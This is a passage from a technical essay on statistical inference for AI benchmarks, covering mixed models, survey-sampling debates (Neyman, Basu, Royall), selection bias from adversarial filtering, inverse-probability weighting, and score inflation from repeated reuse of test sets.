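*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, February 2026) compares methods for estimating fixed-benchmark accuracy (its "benchmark accuracy") and population accuracy (its "generalized accuracy"). It uses simulated data and the results of 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond; BIG-Bench Hard, which collects reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, a knowledge test in several languages.

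They compare three methods. The simple average uses Miller's standard error with one run per question. The regression-free method also works from averages, but uses repeated runs and has a different standard error for each target. The third is a generalized linear mixed model, which is "mixed" because it combines fixed and random effects. A random effect, such as a question's difficulty, comes from a distribution that the analyst estimates.

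The point estimates were similar under all the methods, but the intervals were not. NIST illustrates the differences with GPQA Diamond:

| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Regression-free | Valid and much narrower | Valid and narrower |
| Mixed model | Not in the comparison | Narrowest, if its assumptions hold |

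The margins in the 200-question example follow the same pattern. Some pairs of language models in NIST's data differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The mixed model is more precise because it makes stronger assumptions. The beta model gained a little precision in the same way, by assuming a particular shape for the success probabilities, which lowered the population margin from 5.6 to about 5.5 points. According to NIST, the mixed model's advantage depends on the model being well specified.

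Mixed models also provide information about the benchmark itself. In GPQA Diamond, the chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty. Some of the language models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. Their answers to each question were more consistent from run to run on the penguin task. Accuracy therefore varied more between questions on that task, because when answers are scored right or wrong and average accuracy is equal, less variation within questions means more variation between them. Extra runs would improve the precision of a population estimate more on "Formal Fallacies", where answers to the same question varied more.

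### Mixed models without priors

An analyst can use a mixed model without using Bayesian methods. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses one with a random effect for each prompt and reports frequentist confidence intervals. Conversely, the analysis of 18 right answers out of 20 was Bayesian but involved hardly any modelling. The decision chart in HiBayES has one step for whether the data have a hierarchy and a later step for whether the analyst wants to use prior knowledge.

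In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) model the success probabilities with a mixture of beta distributions, fitted by maximum likelihood with no prior on its parameters. They use a few runs per question to estimate quantities such as the chance that an AI model succeeds 60 times in a row. With five runs on each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, their 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. The intervals contained the value calculated from 80 runs for all 20 AI models and all three measures.

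That is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 80 runs used the same 30 problems. They give a value for the fixed benchmark, while the intervals also allow for a different choice of problems. Intervals that wide should contain the fixed-benchmark value nearly every time. Testing their coverage properly would require new problems.

Priors are most useful when a level of the hierarchy has few groups. With only two or three, maximum likelihood can give a very unstable estimate of the variance between them, sometimes zero. A prior stabilises the estimate, but the result then depends partly on the prior, as it did with the two domains in HiBayES.

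### Priors, exchangeability and difficulty

Luettgau and colleagues respond to the objection that priors are subjective by noting that analysts have to state them, so others can criticise them. They recommend prior predictive checks, in which the analyst simulates results from the prior before fitting and checks whether they are plausible. In their two-domain example, most simulations would have given nearly equal accuracies for coding and reasoning, a sign that the prior was too narrow. Analysts can also repeat the calculation with several reasonable priors and report how much the answer changes.

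A good prior doesn't correct a wrong assumption about how the questions relate to each other. The simplest statistical models treat questions as exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the probability of any set of results. An analyst who knows that some questions are about law and others about physics has reason to doubt this. Siska et al. (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, found that performance is correlated across prompts, and that accounting for the correlations can change the ranking of AI models on major benchmarks.

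The usual reply is to assume exchangeability only within groups. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) treats MMLU questions as exchangeable within each subject and subjects as exchangeable within each of four broad domains, but keeps the domains fixed. A single analysis can thus treat one level of a benchmark as fixed and the levels below it as samples.

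The same choice arises for other parts of an evaluation. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives an AI model its tools and carries out its actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted Bayesian mixed models to 22 agent benchmarks to find out whether rankings would hold up under other conditions. For a ranking of AI models on one benchmark, with n tasks and s scaffolds, their measure of reliability is

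V / (V + T/n + S/s + E/(ns))

where V is the variance due to lasting differences between the AI models, T and S are the variances due to models suiting particular tasks and particular scaffolds, and E is the remaining variance. Adding tasks shrinks T/n and E/(ns) but leaves S/s unchanged.

Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 when the scaffold was treated as a fixed part of each system. It ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 when the scaffolds were treated as a sample and the aim was to rank the underlying AI models. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the second set of figures by at most 0.097. These estimates are uncertain because the nine benchmarks in the main dataset had only two or three scaffolds each.

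The assumed distribution of difficulty can also be wrong. Posterior predictive checks catch many such errors by comparing the observed results with results simulated from the fitted statistical model. The table shows how many of the 200 questions in the running example should have each number of right answers in five runs, alongside the counts that two statistical models predict.

| Right answers out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
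|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 37.5 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 117.5 |
| Same success probability for every question | 0.5 | 5.7 | 26.5 | 61.7 | 72.0 | 33.6 |
| Beta distribution with κ = 0.4 | 36.4 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 16.0 | 114.1 |

The second row fits very poorly, although it has the right average accuracy. The pooled margin of 2.8 points relies on the same assumption. The beta distribution is nearly right at the extremes but misplaces some of the questions in the middle. This error should have little effect on an estimate of average accuracy, but it would matter more for an estimate of how often the AI model succeeds 60 times in a row.

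Bowyer and colleagues checked calibration by repeated simulation, which tests the whole procedure. To learn about robustness, the analyst has to generate some of the data from distributions other than the ones she assumes, such as a two-peaked distribution of success probabilities or clusters of unequal strength. If a Bayesian interval keeps roughly its stated coverage under such changes, frequentists have reason to trust it too.

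These methods can't show that unseen questions resemble the observed ones. Suppose a benchmark's makers wrote 1,000 questions and kept the 200 that earlier AI models had failed. A statistical model could fit the answers to those 200 perfectly and still badly underestimate accuracy on the full 1,000. An analysis can leave out the selection step only if the selection is ignorable, which depends on how the makers chose the questions.

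## Whether the way questions were chosen still matters

The basic conditionality principle does not require an evaluator to treat a typical benchmark's questions as given. It requires conditioning only on ancillary statistics, and those questions are not ancillary for population accuracy. How the questions were chosen seems not to matter to an evaluator who does treat them as given, and if the principle required her to do so, the selection would not affect any margin of error.

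### Are the questions ancillary?

Population accuracy is the average of p(x), the model's success probability on question x, over G, the distribution of questions in the population, so it depends on both p(x) and G. If the population contains only easy questions, which the model always gets right, and hard ones, which it always gets wrong, population accuracy equals the share of easy questions. If 140 of a benchmark's 200 questions are easy, that count is the only evidence about their share of the population, and conditioning on the questions would discard it.

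Vovk (2024), in *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness*, also takes an extended conditionality principle from a textbook by Cox and Hinkley. It splits the unknown quantity into a part that interests the analyst and a part that doesn't. A statistic is ancillary in the extended sense if its distribution depends only on the uninteresting part, and the distribution of the remaining data, given the statistic, depends only on the interesting part. Under the principle, the analyst must condition on such a statistic.

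If p(x) is of interest and G is not, the questions pass both tests, because which questions turn up depends on G and how the model answers them depends on p(x). Someone who only wants to know how success varies from question to question would therefore have to treat the questions as fixed. Population accuracy depends on both p(x) and G, so strictly speaking even the extended principle doesn't cover it unless G is known. The principle does cover predicting the model's result on a particular new question, though Vovk thinks applying it there is seriously harmful.

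### Vovk's example

Vovk challenges a rule that the statistician Ronald Fisher promoted all his life. Fisher held that an analyst using regression to predict y from x should condition on the observed values of x, meaning treat them as fixed, even if they came from a random sample. David Sprott, later a prominent follower of Fisher, recalled that a professor had taught him this rule when he was a student. He couldn't find out the reason for it until he went to London to work with Fisher, who convinced him.

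In the example, an analyst has seen a large number n of pairs (x, y). In every pair y equals x, and no value of x occurs twice. She then sees a new value of x and has to predict its y.

If all the pairs are independent draws from one unknown distribution, she can predict y = x with a guaranteed limit on the chance of error. If the new pair broke the pattern, it would be the only exception among n + 1 pairs. Every order of the pairs is equally probable, so the chance that a sole exception comes last is at most 1/(n + 1). With 99 earlier pairs, that is 1%, so the single point y = x is a valid 95% prediction interval. Conformal prediction, which Vovk helped to develop, generalises this reasoning. It tries every possible y for the new case and keeps those that would not make the case too unusual compared with the earlier ones.

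Once we condition on all the xs, each x has its own distribution of y, and without further assumptions these distributions may have nothing in common. The earlier pairs are evidence only about y at their own values of x. The new x is not among those values, so the earlier pairs don't constrain the new y.

Fisher's regressions avoided this problem because they assumed a model. If y is normally distributed around a straight line, every pair helps to locate the line, and the line gives a prediction for the new x. Vovk writes about machine learning, where analysts often assume only that the cases are independent draws from one distribution, and where objects such as the videos he mentions are so complex that the same one hardly ever recurs. He says the observation isn't new but deserves to be better known.

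Vovk's other example of a bad failure is the randomised clinical trial. Conditioning on which patients received the treatment would force the analyst to ignore the randomisation, and with it the most standard statistical tools in medicine. He would keep approximate conditioning as one aim among several. Guarantees that hold within large groups of cases are still possible, so an evaluator could condition on a question's subject.

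Vovk's argument applies to benchmarks if x is a question and y is the model's result, though he doesn't discuss them. In the earlier example, an evaluator drew 1,000 questions at random from a bank of 12,000 and got a score of 70% plus or minus 2.7 points. Suppose the model always answers a given question the same way.

Even under the basic principle, the evaluator should condition on the draw here, because she knows what is in the bank and the chance of drawing any given set is the same whatever the model can do. But once she conditions on the draw, nothing random is left. The model got 700 questions right and 300 wrong, and it could get all of the other 11,000 wrong or all of them right, so its accuracy on the bank could be anything from 5.8% to 97.5%. The likelihood function doesn't narrow this range, because the probability of drawing these 1,000 questions and seeing these results is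 the same for every possible set of answers to the rest. This is the simplest form of the theoretical conflict that Liseo (2023) describes between the likelihood principle and methods that rely on the sampling design.

Conditioning on the benchmark's questions does not turn the narrow margin of error for that fixed set into a margin for accuracy on the whole population of questions. Estimating accuracy on other questions requires relying on how the benchmark's questions were drawn or on a statistical model that links them to the rest. Survey statisticians have argued over these two options since the 1930s.

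### Neyman's random samples and Basu's elephants

Design-based inference, as defined by Valliant (2025), calculates every expectation and variance over the random design that selected the sample. The people or farms in the population have fixed values, and only the selection is random.

Jerzy Neyman made the case for random sampling in 1934 by criticizing a survey by Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani. As Brewer (2014) recounts in *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling*, Gini and Galvani had chosen 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the sample matched the national averages on seven variables. Neyman showed that the sample differed substantially from the country on other important variables. He argued that 29 large districts were too few, that the survey relied on an unrealistic model of the population, and that without random selection Gini and Galvani had no basis for confidence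 intervals. Random sampling would have made the model unnecessary. Neyman wanted intervals whose error rate would hold "whatever the unknown properties of the finite population", a phrase Rao (2011) quotes in *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice*.

Arthur Bowley, who had run one of the first random-sample surveys, wondered whether confidence intervals were "a confidence trick". He wanted to know the chance that the true proportion lay in a given interval. Neyman replied that this was a Bayesian question, which nobody could answer without a prior. Brewer suspects that people accepted Neyman's argument about intervals mainly because he was so clearly right about the sample size and the model.

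To save money, AI evaluators now sometimes choose a subset of a benchmark deliberately, as Gini and Galvani did with their sample. They fit a statistical model to other systems' results, use it to pick a small set of questions, and predict the full score from those. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) cites a comparison of such methods. None consistently beat the plain average of a random subset when the system being tested was more accurate than those used to build the method, as is usually the case with a new system.

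The best-known criticism of design-based inference is a humorous example in Basu (1971), reproduced as *The Circus Example*. A circus owner wants a rough total weight for his 50 elephants and can weigh only one. An elephant named Sambo was of average weight three years ago, and the trainer thinks he still is, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this isn't a random sample. They compromise on a design that selects Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4,900, and they draw Sambo.

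The statistician then insists on using the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each sampled value by its probability of selection. If Sambo weighs y, the estimate for the whole herd is 100y/99, barely more than Sambo's own weight. If they had drawn the big elephant Jumbo, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

Suppose the herd weighs 200 tonnes, Sambo 4 and Jumbo 6. The estimate is 4.04 tonnes if Sambo is drawn and 29,400 if Jumbo is drawn. Its average over all possible draws, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 200, because the estimate divides each elephant's weight by its selection probability and the average multiplies by that probability again. The estimator is therefore unbiased, yet, as *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011) points out, it is far from the true total in every possible sample. As with Cox's two instruments, a good average over draws doesn't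 help someone who knows which draw he got.

The story is unfair to most survey statisticians, who would never choose such a design. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator works well when the selection probabilities are roughly proportional to the values being added up. The statistician could also have used the old records. If the herd weighed 190 tonnes three years ago and Sambo weighed 3.8, scaling the old total by Sambo's growth gives 200 tonnes. The same method would give a sensible answer if Jumbo were sampled instead, provided he had grown at about the same rate. Survey statisticians call this model-assisted estimation. A rough model of the population improves the estimate, and the margin of error still comes from the random design, though a sample of one elephant is too small to provide one. Basu's example still shows that the selection probabilities alone don't determine a good estimate.

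### Royall's models and how they fail

In 1970 Richard Royall proposed reversing Neyman's approach. A statistician should take the sample as given, assume a model of the population, and use it to predict the unmeasured units. In the simplest version, each unit's value y is proportional to its known size x, apart from random error. The estimated total is the sum of the measured values and the predictions for the rest. Its variance is an average over the errors the model could have produced with this sample held fixed, not over the samples that could have been drawn. For a question bank, the corresponding method would add the results on the questions asked to predictions for the others, based on, say, their difficulty ratings.

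Under Royall's model, the most informative sample typically consisted of the largest units. Such a sample would give very poor estimates if small units followed a different pattern, and by 1973 Royall had withdrawn his recommendation to use it. He came to favour balanced samples, in which the average size, the spread of sizes and similar measures match those of the population.

In the 1960s, Brewer tried to discuss models with Morris Hansen, who had led the development of random sampling at the US Census Bureau. Hansen answered "We don't need models" and changed the subject. Valliant reports that Hansen's biggest fear about models was that people would stop using probability sampling, in which every unit has a known, positive chance of selection.

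In 1983 Hansen, William Madow and Benjamin Tepping tested the model-based approach on a population that differed so little from the assumed model that ordinary checks would hardly detect the difference. Rao reports that, with samples of 100, nominal 95% intervals from the model covered the true value about 70% of the time, while model-assisted intervals covered it 94.4% of the time. A larger sample wouldn't have fixed the model-based intervals, because sampling more units narrows an interval without removing the error due to a wrong model.

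Brewer replies on Royall's behalf that a balanced sample would have prevented the distortion. This is a fair defence of models, but it relies on how the sample is chosen, so even Royall's method is safe only with suitably chosen samples.

Roderick Little answered Hansen and his colleagues by recommending only models whose estimates approach the truth as a sample from the actual design grows. For example, if the design divides the population into strata, the model should let each stratum have its own mean. *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm* (Little, 2022) develops this into a general position, usually called calibrated Bayes. The analyst computes a Bayesian posterior from the observed data, but picks a model that includes the features of the design and whose 95% credible intervals would cover the truth about 95% of the time in repeated sampling.

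He gives an example of why coverage alone isn't enough. Seven measurements have a standard deviation of 1, but the analyst knows that the true standard deviation is 1.5. The textbook t interval has a margin of 0.93, and its coverage over repeated samples is exactly 95% if the data are normal. Using the known standard deviation gives a margin of 1.11. The t interval is narrower because this sample's standard deviation is below the true value, which is not a good reason to prefer it.

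Rao is not convinced that the compromise is always available, because for complicated designs he finds it unclear how to find a model with the required property or how to get accurate variances from it. Brewer would also combine the two approaches, giving more weight to the model in small samples and to the design in large ones.

A combination of this kind has worked well on at least one set of AI benchmarks. Kawano and colleagues estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 types of task, using a random tenth of the questions, or about 27 per type. Estimates based only on each type's own answers were typically off by 8.2 percentage points. The error fell to 5.9 points when they fed design-based estimates into a hierarchical Bayesian model, together with data on how earlier systems had done on each question. Coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true accuracy, stayed between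 93% and 95%. They measured these errors against phi-4's results on all 9,324 questions.

### Ignorable selection

Bayesians condition on everything they observe, so it may seem that they can forget how the sample arose. Little credits Donald Rubin with working out, in papers from 1976 and 1978, when that is true. Let Y be the model's results on all the questions in the population, Z the recorded information about them, such as subject and source, and S the record of which questions ended up in the benchmark. The most important case is

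P(S | Y, Z) = P(S | Z)

The equation means that, once Z is known, the chance of selecting a given set of questions doesn't depend on how the model would do on them. The selection is then ignorable, so the analyst doesn't need to model it as long as her model of the results includes Z. If the equation doesn't hold, the choice of questions is evidence about the missing results, and an analysis that ignores it is wrong by Bayesian standards too.

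Random sampling guarantees that the equation holds, so a Bayesian has a reason to randomise even though her final calculation doesn't average over the samples she might have drawn.

Few benchmark makers choose their questions by random sampling. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks, found random or stratified sampling in 17.1% of them and convenience sampling in 27.0%. It gives the reuse of AIME problems as an example of convenience sampling. Contestants sit that exam without a calculator, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a model's score may not carry over to problems with awkward numbers. Siska et al. also doubt that benchmark prompts are generally a random sample from any distribution of interest, and add that this distribution depends on the intended use.

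### Four ways of building a benchmark

To save computing time, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) drew 1,000 questions at random from each benchmark with more than 1,000. It stratified the draws for benchmarks about particular demographic groups. This selection is ignorable if the larger benchmark is the population, but it can't correct problems with how the larger benchmark was built. The analysis also has to account for the sampling design. For the CALM benchmark, the first step was to draw 17 question templates, so the standard error should be clustered by template.

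Refusals can also make a random sample of questions unrepresentative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. If an evaluator scored it only on the other 334, its refusals would have determined which questions counted, and it probably refuses some kinds more often than others.

Whether the selection of Zhou and colleagues' recent LeetCode problems is ignorable depends on which population the analyst wants to draw conclusions about. The set contains nearly all the problems from its own period, so selection matters little there. For next month's problems, the analyst has to assume that LeetCode's editors will keep setting the same kind of problem, which is plausible over a month but less so over five years. For the site's whole archive, the selection is probably not ignorable. Older problems and their solutions are more likely to be in a model's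 training data, so date affects success, and a sample with no old problems can't show how much, even if the analyst includes date in the statistical model.

**Questions that earlier models failed.** A common way to keep a benchmark hard is to include only questions that existing models fail. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 expert-level questions. Candidate questions were tested on leading language models before submission and rejected if the models could answer them. Selection therefore depends directly on earlier models' results. Because models tend to fail the same questions, the equation does not hold for later models either.

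A filter can even reverse a comparison. The two models in the earlier paired example scored 70% and 63% on the same 200 questions. The table shows their scores, from those same runs, on the questions that would remain if either model had been used as the filter.

| Questions kept | Number | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 70% | 63% |
| Those the first model failed | 60 | 0% | 12% |
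| Those the second model failed | 74 | 28% | 0% |

The model used as the filter comes last each time. On a second run it would score somewhat above zero, because it failed some questions by bad luck, but it would still be at a disadvantage.

Real filters have a similar effect. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered test sets with 18 different models. Filtering with stronger models lowered scores more for all the models tested. In smaller experiments on two datasets that people had written to fool a particular model, that model scored disproportionately low.

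*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) removed legal multiple-choice questions that a model could answer from the options alone. The filtering continued until Claude Haiku 4.5, with the question hidden, scored 20.4% on the remaining items. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items, also without seeing the question. There was some sign that the remaining items reflect which model was used to filter them, but this pattern is based on twelve data points and depends mostly on one of them.

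A filtered benchmark can still show whether newer models solve problems that older ones got wrong, and a model's accuracy on that fixed set of questions is as well defined as on any other. But the score doesn't estimate accuracy on expert questions in general, and a margin of error calculated from the questions left after filtering doesn't change that.

**Volunteer submissions.** Humanity's Last Exam also depended on which experts chose to contribute and which questions they submitted. If only the mix of subjects were distorted, an analyst could include subject in Z and reweight to any mix she wanted. But within a subject, contributors who know that a question must stump current AI models will presumably submit the ones they expect to do so, and nobody recorded the questions they thought of but didn't submit. An analyst can model this selection, but she can't check her model using the submitted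 questions alone.

### What happens when a biased sample grows

Kawano and colleagues recommend probability samples for AI evaluation for this reason, and they demonstrate the alternative on PRISM, a dataset of 68,371 ratings, from 1 to 100, that 1,500 people gave to responses from 21 language models. At each turn of a conversation, the participant saw several responses, rated them all and picked one. The picked responses averaged 81.7 and the rejected ones 54.1.

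The researchers drew samples in which a picked response was 0.54 times as likely to appear as a rejected one, then analysed them as if they were random. They estimated average satisfaction for each of 63 combinations of language model and conversation type, repeated this 100 times and compared the results with the full data. The bias persisted as the samples grew, while the coverage of the 95% intervals fell well below 95%. With random samples of the same data, coverage was 95.0% when they sampled a tenth of the ratings and 94.8% for a fifth.

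The selection was not extreme. In samples of 5% of the data, the correlation between a response's rating and its inclusion was only about 0.03, and the resulting bias was similar to that of a typical online survey panel that people choose to join. Kawano and colleagues cite the statistician Xiao-Li Meng's point that when selection is biased, more data can make us more confident in a wrong answer.

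Suppose a model's true population accuracy is about 70%, but the way the questions were chosen lowers its expected score by 3 points. With 200 questions and one run each, the standard error is 3.2 points, and the usual 95% interval still covers the true accuracy 85% of the time. With 2,000 questions, the standard error is 1.0 point and coverage falls to 17%. With 20,000, coverage is practically zero. The advice to use at least 1,000 questions therefore helps only if the selection is sound.

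Prediction-powered inference doesn't solve the problem either. This method uses an automated judge to grade every response, then uses the human grades in the sample to correct the judge's average error, so a biased sample biases the correction. On PRISM, the judge's scores for picked and rejected responses differed by about 5 points, while the human ratings differed by about 28, so the judge's scores didn't reflect most of the difference that was distorting the sample.

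The demonstration shows that a small dependence between selection and results can ruin an interval, and that collecting more of the same data makes the interval worse. Because the researchers built this bias in on purpose, the demonstration doesn't show how large the bias is in any published benchmark.

### Correcting a score with known probabilities

Someone who knew the selection rates in the PRISM demonstration could have removed the bias by giving each picked response 1/0.54, or 1.85, times the weight of a rejected one. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator from the elephant story, put to better use. If the population has M questions, question i enters the sample with probability πᵢ, and yᵢ is the model's result on it, the estimate is

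μ̂ = (1/M) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

with the sum running over the sampled questions. A question that had one chance in ten of selection stands for itself and nine others.

The benchmark makers discussed above wrote 1,000 questions and kept the 200 that earlier models had failed. Suppose they also keep a random 80 of the 800 questions that earlier models got right. A new model correctly answers 60 of the 200 and 76 of the 80.

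| Group | Written | Kept | πᵢ | Right answers | Weighted right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models failed | 200 | 200 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Earlier models succeeded | 800 | 80 | 1/10 | 76 | 760 |
| Total | 1,000 | 280 | | 136 | 820 |

The model scores 30% on the hard questions alone and 49% on all 280 questions without weighting. The weighted estimate for the full 1,000 questions is 82%. If the model's answers never vary, the 95% margin of error is about 3.6 points, all of it from the 80 sampled questions. This margin is a little rough because the model got only four of those 80 wrong. The benchmark's makers can still publish the 30% as a measure of progress on hard problems.

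Corrections can be far larger when the cases of interest are rare. *AMLworld-Compact* tests whether language models can spot money laundering among about a million synthetic transactions, of which 0.12% are illicit. The test set keeps all 1,251 illicit transactions and samples twice as many legitimate ones. If a system flags every transaction, about 33.3% of its flags are correct on this set, compared with only 0.123% on the full data. Weighting recovers the second figure. Seven language models did hardly better, with about a third of their flags correct before weighting and roughly one in 800 after.

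Large weights also make an estimate noisy, as they did with Jumbo. In tests with conventional classifiers, the 95% intervals for a combined measure of precision and recall averaged 27 to 55 points wide at the released sample sizes. A reader would learn little from intervals that wide. They covered the true value at least 99.6% of the time, more than the intended 95%, so they were wider than necessary.

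Weighting cannot correct for selection when some questions had no chance of being chosen. If the makers discard all 800 questions that earlier models solved, πᵢ is zero for those questions, and no weighting of the remaining 200 can account for them. Keeping a random tenth of the 800 avoids this and adds only 80 questions, but the makers have to do it before they discard the rest.

Weighting also requires a list of the population, such as a question bank or a log of conversations with a deployed system. Nobody has a list of all possible olympiad problems, so a benchmark of them has no selection probabilities to invert. A population margin then depends on a judgement that the chosen problems resemble the ones left out. The benchmark's makers can support that judgement by publishing how they found, filtered and rejected questions.

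## How repeated use of a test set biases scores

Suppose a benchmark's makers drew its questions at random from a large bank. A model's score is then an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on the whole bank, provided the developer chose the model before seeing any scores. If she chose it because it scored well, the score is usually higher than that accuracy, even if the questions are secret.

A different sample of questions would have favoured different models, and the developer would have kept one of those instead. The questions are a random sample for any candidate considered alone, but the developer chose the winner partly because these particular questions suited it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the general problem as a series of analyses of one dataset, each of which may depend on the results of earlier ones.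 An analysis that would be reliable on fresh data is no longer guaranteed to be reliable when its design depends on those results.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) notes that repeated use of a test set can bias scores even if nobody sees the questions or trains on them, because the scores themselves carry information about the test set. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) points out that researchers also copy settings and code from each other's published models, and so pick up some of what the makers of those models learned from the test set.

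If the selected model always gives the same answers, its score is exactly its accuracy on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, however the developer chose it. The error arises when someone uses that score to estimate the model's accuracy on other questions.

### The best of twenty variants

Suppose a developer tests 20 variants of a model on 500 questions, once each, and publishes the best score. Every variant has a population accuracy of 70%, and their errors are independent. Each score has a standard error of 2.05 points. The largest of 20 independent normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant scores about 73.8% on average, 3.8 points above its population accuracy. The usual 95% interval around the best score contains 70% only about 57% of the time.

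Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's curse* reproduces an example by Smith and Winkler in which three options are equally good, but the highest of their three unbiased estimates is on average 0.85 standard errors too high. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. In the developer's case, it would be 5.1 points with 100 variants and 6.6 with 1,000.

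Run-to-run variation causes part of the bias. If the between-question and within-question variances are 0.15 and 0.06, as in the earlier 200-question example, running the winner again on the same 500 questions would give about 72.7% on average. This is 1.1 points below its first score, which was raised by chance variation in the model's answers and so overstated even the fixed-benchmark accuracy. The other 2.7 points of bias come from questions that happen to suit this variant, and would disappear only if it were tested on new questions.

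Independent errors give the largest bias. Real variants tend to fail the same questions, so their scores differ less by chance. If the correlation between any two variants' results is r, the bias is √(1 − r) times what it would be with independent errors. At r = 0.7, the top of the range Anthropic found for frontier models, the bias would be 2.1 points.

### Correcting the winner's score

The simplest remedy is to choose the variant on 250 of the questions and score it on the other 250. The score is then unbiased, but its standard error rises to 2.9 points. The result also depends on which questions fall in each half.

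Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, repeat the split and average the results. Their method, SIREN, starts after a developer has finished searching for good prompts and frozen a shortlist. It needs evaluation questions that the search didn't use. It works as follows.

1. Split the evaluation questions at random into two halves.
2. Score every prompt on the first half, and give prompts with higher scores more weight.
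3. Average the prompts' scores on the second half, using those weights.
4. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

SIREN estimates the margin of error by randomly reweighting the questions 2,000 times. This accounts for each question's effect on both the weights and the final scores, without repeating the search.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, using 11 open-weight models, two prompt-search methods and four search budgets. Averaged over models and budgets, the winning prompt's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was between −0.20 and +0.08 points.

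This comparison favors SIREN because the reference value applies SIREN's own weighting rule to the same table of answers, with 100,000 splits. SIREN's small error therefore shows mainly that ten splits give nearly the same result as 100,000, and is weak evidence about new questions. The rule also gives the shortlisted prompts nearly equal weights. A prompt that scores 35% gets only about 5% more weight than one that scores 30%, so the reference is close to a plain average of the shortlist. Some of the winner's gap of 1.0 to 3.1 points may reflect a prompt that really is better than average, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap mixes estimation error with a difference between reporting rules.

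Another baseline isolates the selection effect better. It picks the single best prompt on one half of the questions, scores it on the other half and averages over repeated splits. Its scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winning prompt's score on the full set. This gap is a reasonable estimate of the winner's curse in these experiments, though it may be slightly too high, because picking the best prompt is less reliable with half the questions than with all of them.

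SIREN's guarantee applies when the shortlist is fixed and the evaluation questions are fresh. SIREN can't correct a score on questions the developer already used to build the prompts.

### 401 random guessers

A developer who uses test scores to build the next model can bias the scores much more than one who only picks the best-scoring model. Suppose 401 models guess at random on a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and each model's answer to a given question never changes. Their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and the best model scores about 51.5%.

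The developer learns only the scores. She reverses every answer of each guesser that scored below 50%, so a score of 49.6% becomes 50.4%. The guessers now average 50.4%. She then submits one more model, which answers each question by majority vote of the 401 guessers.

On a typical question, the expected number of right votes is 401 × 0.504, or about 1.6 more than half. The number of right votes is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 10, so its mean is 0.16 standard deviations above half. The majority vote therefore scores about 56% on the test, with an apparent margin of error of 1 point, but 50% on new questions.

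Each guesser's score contains a little information about the right answers, far too little to be useful alone, and the vote combines this information. For k guessers and n questions, the false gain is about √(k/n)/π while it remains small, so four times as many guessers would nearly double it. The vote's 56% is a correct score for these 10,000 questions, and the vote would get the same score on them every time.

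*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a similar attack that keeps the better guessers and discards the rest, which would give a score of about 54.5% here. Few developers submit random guesses, but many keep changes that raise the score and drop changes that lower it. If some of those changes make no real difference, keeping the ones that raise the score by chance inflates it in the same way.

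If developers fix t models before testing any of them on N questions, the largest error among their scores grows only as √(log t/N). Arora and Zhang contrast this with adaptive reuse, where the error can grow as √(t/N) and the test set may become useless once t exceeds N. These are worst cases, and the errors for later models may be much smaller.

Arora and Zhang also use the length of a model's description to limit how much reusing a test set can bias the model's score. If k bits suffice to describe how to reproduce a model, there are at most 2ᵏ such models, and the gap between the model's error rates on N test examples and on new data is at most of order √(k/N). The description has to make sense to an expert who has learned nothing since the test set was created, because later knowledge might come from the test set itself. They describe ResNet-152, an image classifier with an error rate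 of 4.49% on 50,000 test images, in 426 bits. With 95% confidence, its error rate on new images from the same source is then at most 7.39%. This assumes the expert already knew the methods of an earlier classifier, AlexNet. Without that knowledge, the description takes 729 bits and the limit is 8.49%.

### The reusable holdout

Thresholdout, an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, limits what scores reveal about a hidden holdout set. It also uses a training set from the same source, which the developer can study freely.

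1. The developer submits a model, or any other quantity she wants to average over the data.
2. The algorithm calculates the average on both sets.
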